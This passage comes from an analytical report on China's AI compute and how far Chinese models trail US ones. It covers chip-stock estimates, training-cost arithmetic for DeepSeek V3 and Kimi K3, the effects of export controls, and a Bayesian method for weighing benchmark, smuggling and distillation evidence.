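| Total | 364,000 | 1,410,000 | 2,789,000 |

China's total would reach about 4.5 million by the end of the year under the central figures, not counting any growth in rentals, other Chinese companies' chips or the graphics cards. Some of Huawei's 2026 chips will not be running until 2027.

### Idle chips and unsuitable ones

For training, the low and central columns of the first table leave out H20s, a similar AMD chip and all Chinese-made chips. This is strict, because some labs do train on Chinese chips, but Epoch reports that DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascends failed even with Huawei's engineers on site. The high column counts every chip, on the assumption that all of them can train a large model.

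The excluded chips are still useful for serving customers. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users Chinese labs with many H20s can serve.

Many chips are also idle, or working well below full speed. In a companion article, ChinaTalk worked backward from the computing needed to train and run China's models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It assumed that 20% of the country's installed computing power is at work at any moment, so the models would need

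2.8 million × 0.20 = 560,000

The demand is equivalent to about 560,000 H100s running at full speed. The article's range for utilization is 10% to 30%, so meeting that demand would take 5.6 million chips at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. The match between the two articles' estimates is encouraging, but they would not have matched under a different, equally reasonable utilization assumption.

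Chinese and American companies' chips both stand idle some of the time, so a comparison of the two countries' computing power should discount both for idle time or neither.

### What one training run needs

Of the six or so operations that training takes per active parameter for each token, two make the prediction and four work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed

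6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, this stage of DeepSeek's training would take 2.3 million chip-hours, or 47 days on the 2,048 chips it used. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.66 million chip-hours, so the estimate is only 13% too low.

Kimi K3 is much larger. Published counts of the active parameters in K3 and its update range from 50 billion to 104 billion. If Moonshot trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, training would have taken 1.1 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100s could do that in 32 to 66 days. That many H100s would be about 0.3% of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026.

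A laboratory needs far more than this over a year. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. K3 would therefore use as much arithmetic serving customers as it took to train once it had handled

3 × 36 trillion = 108 trillion tokens.

If we assume that a busy service handles a trillion tokens a day, it would use as much computing as the training run in three and a half months, and 3.4 times as much in a full year.

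If Moonshot resembles MiniMax and Z.ai, whose final training runs used less than half of their research computing, its other research used at least as much computing as its final run. On these assumptions, the final run accounts for less than a fifth of Moonshot's computation for the year. Its share of chip-hours is probably smaller still, because chips that serve customers spend more of their time waiting for data from memory than chips used for training.

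The number of chips one run needs is a poor indicator of how many experiments a laboratory had to skip or how many customers it turned away.

### Do the controls hold Chinese laboratories back?

DeepSeek's footnote about V4 Pro and Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after it launched K3 point to a shortage of computing power. K3's higher price is weaker evidence, because K3 is much larger than K2.6 and costs more to run.

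The Institute for Progress notes that large American cloud companies also say they lack the AI computing power to meet demand, even though US export controls don't limit what they install at home. So Chinese laboratories would probably face some shortage of chips even without the controls.

Prices inside China are better evidence of what constrains buyers. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $114,000 a chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers could not have pushed prices so high if money were their main constraint.

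But Beijing causes part of that scarcity by blocking imports of most licensed H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips. For the newer Blackwell chips, US controls are the main barrier, and servers with them cost more than 20 million yuan.

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the American technology industry. Critics of the controls add that scarcity forces China to build its own chips faster. Huawei's output has risen. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia lawfully delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch also says the controls could help Huawei improve its software, because labs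 that can't get Nvidia chips have to find and report flaws in Huawei's.

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the export controls should stay. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand even at full production, so American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. It also argues that Beijing would keep protecting its chipmakers whatever Washington did. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s supports this second claim and weakens the case that selling more chips would now slow Huawei down, but it doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls.

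The controls also limit the industry they are said to stimulate, because they keep SMIC from buying the machines it needs to make denser chips and Huawei from buying foreign HBM. Epoch concludes that they have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive but haven't stopped it.

Chip scarcity has probably led Chinese labs to get more from each chip. That does less to close the gap with American companies, which can read the same technical papers and apply the methods to far more hardware.

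The controls appear to limit how many experiments Chinese labs can run and how many customers they can serve much more than their ability to train a strong model. The effect on Chinese chipmaking should become clearer in 2027, after Huawei has used up its foreign memory. If Huawei's chip output then falls, the HBM controls are working roughly as Epoch expects. If output keeps rising, either CXMT is expanding faster than forecast, Huawei is using more of the slower memory, or smugglers are supplying more HBM than anyone has counted.

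## Combining the signals into one assessment

Benchmark scores, indictments and chip estimates that come out in the same week can describe different years, and none of them is reliable enough to use alone. A small team can still combine them once a month if it dates each item carefully and decides in advance how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The team should treat how far behind Chinese models are and why they are behind as separate questions, because the same lag can have several causes.

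### What to record each month

Most of the sources are free. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page collects its work on how far open models trail proprietary ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests on some leading Chinese models.

| What to record | Source | How often it changes | Period it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and US scores, and the lag | Epoch AI | After major releases, sometimes weeks later | Training in the months before release |
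| Results on private tests | CAISI, AISI | A few times a year | Training in the months before release |
| Open-weight share of flagships | Developers' announcements | Monthly | The present |
| New base model or update, and points gained | Model files, technical reports | With each release | Training in the months before release |
| Queues, prices and usage limits | Developers' websites | Weekly | The present |
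| Distillation campaigns | American developers, US agencies | Irregularly | Weeks to nearly two years earlier |
| Smuggling cases | Justice Department | Irregularly | Seven months to almost four years earlier |
| Total computing power | Epoch AI, ChinaTalk | About once a year | The end of the previous year |
| Export rules | BIS | Irregularly | From the day a rule takes effect |

On the last working day of each month, the team would:

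1. Save a dated copy of every source. Epoch AI revises old scores, so anyone checking the assessment later needs the numbers the team had at the time.
2. Enter each new item with two dates, when the event happened and when it became public.
3. Calculate the lag between public models and give it as a range.
4. Have two people separately judge how likely each new item would be under each explanation, then compare their answers.
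5. Update the probabilities, check the rules for changing the assessment, and write down at least one forecast that can turn out wrong.

Reports that share a source count as one piece of evidence. AsiaOne and Deccan Chronicle both carried the Reuters review of Chinese distillation documents on November 17, 2026, so a team that logged both articles would count one investigation twice.

### Putting the evidence on one timeline

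Chips can't improve a model until someone has installed them and trained something on them:

earliest release affected = arrival of chips + installation + base training + post-training

Suppose installing chips takes one month, and pre-training and post-training take two months each. Chips would then start to affect released models five months after they arrive. Copied answers need only post-training, so they could have an effect within about two months. These timings are assumptions, though two months is about the top of the range estimated earlier for training K3's base model on ten thousand H100s.

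| Evidence | Became public | Describes | Could affect models released from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged Super Micro shipments | March 2026 | April to May 2025 | September 2025 |
| Alibaba's alleged distillation | June 2026 | April to June 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| First H200 deliveries | July to August 2026 | July to August 2026 | December 2026 |
| California smuggling case | October 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | Mid-2023 |
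| Limits on new rentals abroad | November 2026 | From November 19, 2026 | April 2027 |

The team should use the California case to revise its estimate for 2024, and should change its current estimate only slightly. Sorting the evidence by publication date would wrongly group the case with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because both appeared in October 2026.

### Three explanations for a narrowing lag

Before explaining a narrowing lag, the team has to check that the lag has narrowed, by comparing one release day with another.

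If the narrowing is real, Chinese laboratories may have found better methods and got more from the chips analysts already know about. They may also have hidden compute, meaning more chips than public estimates include, or be distilling more from American models. These causes can overlap. Reuters described distillation as a way to offset the chip controls, and a laboratory with more chips can also process more copied answers. For the calculation, the team therefore asks which cause matters most, meaning the one without which the lag would have been longest.

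The table rates the strength of each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if an explanation is right divided by the probability of seeing it if that explanation is wrong. Weak means a ratio below 2, moderate means 2 to 5, and strong means more than 5. The ratings are judgments, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Explanation it favors | Strength |
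|---|---|---|
| The lag shrinks on private tests as much as on public ones | Better methods or hidden compute | Weak |
| Outside engineers confirm that a published design saves computing | Better methods | Moderate |
| A much larger base model appears soon after the last one | Hidden compute | Moderate |
| A laboratory releases quick updates to an old base model | Better methods or distillation | Weak |
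| Customers face queues or paused subscriptions | Either of the others over hidden compute | Weak |
| A smuggling case involves more chips than the estimates allow for | Hidden compute, in the year of the shipments | Moderate |
| An American company detects a distillation campaign | Distillation | Weak |
| A model is weak mainly where American models refuse to answer | Distillation | Moderate |
| Progress slows after American companies cut off access | Distillation | Strong |
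| A flagship becomes proprietary | None of the three | – |

A detected campaign to collect another model's answers is weak evidence, because a laboratory would run one even if the answers helped only a little. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* makes this point about Moonshot. A smuggling case adds nothing to the assessment if the compute estimates already include it. For example, Epoch AI's estimate already counts much of the Super Micro case, so a conviction might not reveal any hidden compute.

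The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that a design change matched earlier results with 20% less training compute, which lets a laboratory do 25% more training on the same chips. This is evidence of better methods, but the saving is small for a model 2.7 times the size of K2.

The Decoder reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* that K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. Distillation doesn't easily explain that weakness, because American models answer mathematics questions and a model distilled from them could learn from those answers. Distillation is a more plausible explanation for K3's poor hacking results, which The Decoder linked to the distillation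 allegations.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Before looking at new evidence, the team gives better methods a probability of 50%, hidden compute 20% and distillation 30%. Bayes' rule says how to update them:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ sum of (old probability × likelihood) for all three

The likelihood is the chance of seeing the evidence if a given explanation is right. The evidence might be that a laboratory releases a much larger base model only a few months after its last one.

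| | Old probability | Likelihood of the release | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 43% |
| Hidden compute | 20% | 50% | 0.10 | 43% |
| Distillation | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 13% |

Prosecutors then announce a smuggling case involving far more chips than the estimates had allowed for. If the case is independent of the release, the team multiplies the products by a second set of likelihoods:

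| | Product so far | Likelihood of the case | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 0.10 | 20% | 0.020 | 23% |
| Hidden compute | 0.10 | 60% | 0.060 | 70% |
| Distillation | 0.03 | 20% | 0.006 | 7% |

Two moderately strong pieces of evidence have raised hidden compute from 20% to 70%. But they are probably not independent. An impressive Chinese model makes officials and journalists look harder for smuggled chips, so a case becomes more likely to surface after the release whichever explanation is right. The team should ask how likely the case is given that the release has already happened:

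| | Product so far | Likelihood of the case, given the release | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 0.10 | 40% | 0.040 | 33% |
| Hidden compute | 0.10 | 70% | 0.070 | 57% |
| Distillation | 0.03 | 40% | 0.012 | 10% |

The probability of hidden compute is now 57%, down about 12 points. The release alone puts it at 43%, and the smuggling case adds 14 points. The case added 26 points when the team treated the two signals as independent. It would add nothing if it had surfaced only because of the attention the release drew.

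The starting probabilities affect the result even more. If the team had begun with 10% for hidden compute, 55% for better methods and 35% for distillation, the final figure for hidden compute would be 38%. An honest report would therefore give hidden compute a 40% to 70% chance of being the main cause in this example.

### What the method would have said in 2026

At the end of April 2026, the evidence conflicted. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) had just reported Stanford's finding of a 2.7% gap between US and Chinese models. But Alibaba had closed several models, and DeepSeek V4 had arrived months later than observers expected. On May 1, CAISI put V4 eight months behind the US frontier and wrote that the American lead tended to be about that long.

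An analyst using this method would have ignored the 2.7% figure, which is meaningless on Arena's scale, and treated the closures as neutral. They would have taken the wait for V4 as slight evidence against hidden compute. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the ECI, so the April assessment would have been a lag of five to eight months, with no clear sign that it was narrowing.

It would also have included a forecast. At 14 points a year, the best Chinese score would rise from K2.6's 151.0 on April 20 to about

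151.0 + 14 × 87 ÷ 365 ≈ 154.3

on July 16. Errors in the two models' scores alone would allow for about 2.9 points either way, or 151.4 to 157.2. K3 scored 157.3, just above the range. It was three points better than expected, or about two and a half months of Chinese progress at that pace. The range should have been wider, though, because progress comes in jumps when laboratories release new base models.

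K3 was therefore a mild surprise, and some reactions to it were much too strong. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the commanding American lead was gone, based partly on Arena rankings. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* relayed an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute that China had caught up. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* put K3 at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and K3's later ECI score supports that estimate.

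K3 would not have changed the probabilities of the three explanations much either. It came a year after Moonshot's previous base model, so it doesn't match the quick release in the worked example, and it needed only a small fraction of China's known chips to train. With invented likelihoods of 40% under hidden compute and 30% under each of the other two explanations, K3 would have raised the probability of hidden compute only from 20% to 25%.

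In between, government tests could have misled the team into thinking that the lag had shrunk from eight months in April to six in July. CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that model about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The ECI lag barely changed between K2.6 and K3, so the apparent progress may have come largely from the choice of models and tests. CAISI had not tested K2.6, the best Chinese model in April, and had dropped its abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

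This back-test uses ECI scores from September, which a team in April would not have had, and it covers only one surprise.

### Correcting for deliberate distortion

**Selective benchmarks** make a model look better than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. Nathan Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores because they need to appear close to the frontier to raise money and attract users. A team should record developers' own results but change its assessment only in response to tests that someone else chose before seeing the scores.

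Companies use **timed announcements** to exploit the attention around an event, as Moonshot did when it launched K3 just before the Shanghai AI conference. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported allegations of paid influencers around the October launch. Waiting for independent tests and averaging progress over at least six months remove most of the effect.

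**Withheld models** can distort the lag in either direction. The report should state that its figure covers only public models and give a separate, wider range for the laboratories. If Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access that officials discussed in the summer, Chinese laboratories could appear to fall behind while improving as fast as before. In that case, the team should not treat a longer lag in public models as evidence of slower progress.

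Politics affects which smuggling cases become public and when. Officials who want tighter controls have reason to publicize a case before a vote in Congress, while those who want more chips sold have reason to delay it. Measuring smuggling by the dates and sizes of shipments instead of the number of announcements reduces this distortion, but it still misses cases that officials have dropped.

### Fixing the rules in advance

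The State of AI Report, an annual survey that grades its own predictions, shows the problem with loose criteria. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-led frontier on a major leaderboard. Before the grading, the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that the result should cover broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." K3 then came first on Arena's web development board, and the report's *AI predictions for 2027* graded the prediction a hit, while noting that K3 led only one task leaderboard.

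A rule needs an exact measure, a threshold and an action. Reasonable ones for 2027 would be:

| Reading | Change to the assessment |
|---|---|
| Two record-setting Chinese models in a row are less than three months behind on the ECI at release | Report that the lag is narrowing |
| Two in a row are more than eight months behind at release | Report that the lag is widening |
| A Chinese base model takes more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train | Double the odds of hidden compute |
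| A case shows at least 100,000 H100-equivalents reaching China that the estimates omit | Double the odds of hidden compute for the year of the shipments |
| By March 9, 2027, Chinese updates make unusually large gains only in skills that Claude Fable 5.2 shows customers | Double the odds of distillation |
| American companies cut off access and Chinese gains halve over the next six months | Multiply the odds of distillation by five |
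| An outside group matches a leading Chinese model using its published methods and a known number of chips | Double the odds of better methods |

The thresholds have to be larger than the errors in the data. The error in a single model's score can shift the lag by months, so one model can't establish a trend. Results can differ even when the same agency repeats a test. On July 8, CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a hacking test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave 24% for the same model 15 days later.

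The computing threshold is two to five times the rough estimate for K3. A run of that size would occupy ten thousand H100s for almost five months. Version numbers, share prices and single leaderboard wins should never change the assessment on their own.

### Published trackers and forecasts

AISI runs the most useful government tracker, though it covers only hacking. In July it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes the method, which compared models on 70 narrow tests and found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on December 8 that the gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. That lag of roughly four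 months is close to the overall lag the method would have given in April, which suggests that Chinese labs are keeping pace at hacking.

Forecasts that extrapolate from one index have done badly. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that open-weight models would match proprietary ones on December 3, 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported the next day that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best proprietary models. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

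scaling01 published several forecasts in July, most of them with ranges, which makes them easier to score:

| Forecast | Central estimate | Range | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3's ECI, predicted from its Artificial Analysis score | 158.3 | 154.5 to 162.0 (80%) | 157.3, inside the range |
| Moonshot reaches an ECI of 161 | December 23, 2026 | November 7, 2026 to February 22, 2027 (90%) | Open |
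| Z.ai reaches 161 | December 31, 2026 | October 24, 2026 to April 21, 2027 (90%) | Open |
| The trend for all Chinese models reaches 161 | March 7, 2027 | December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027 (90%) | Open |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | None given | Open |

If Epoch AI gives K3.1 Pro at least 161, the Moonshot forecast will have been too cautious.

Lambert's bets are harder to score. He expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have funding trouble as early as late 2026 and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since raised billions of dollars, so the leading start-ups have not had the funding trouble he predicted. He also bet that changes in distillation would not decide the balance of capabilities. An effective cutoff of access would test this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are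 under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a gap of "up to nine months", which almost any outcome would satisfy.

The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions since 2018, a strict hit rate of 48%. That doesn't show whether its judgment is good, because some predictions were much easier than others and it attached no probabilities to them. A monthly team can avoid this problem by giving each forecast a probability p and calculating its Brier score:

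(p − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a team whose average stays above that after a few dozen forecasts should lower its confidence or change its likelihoods.
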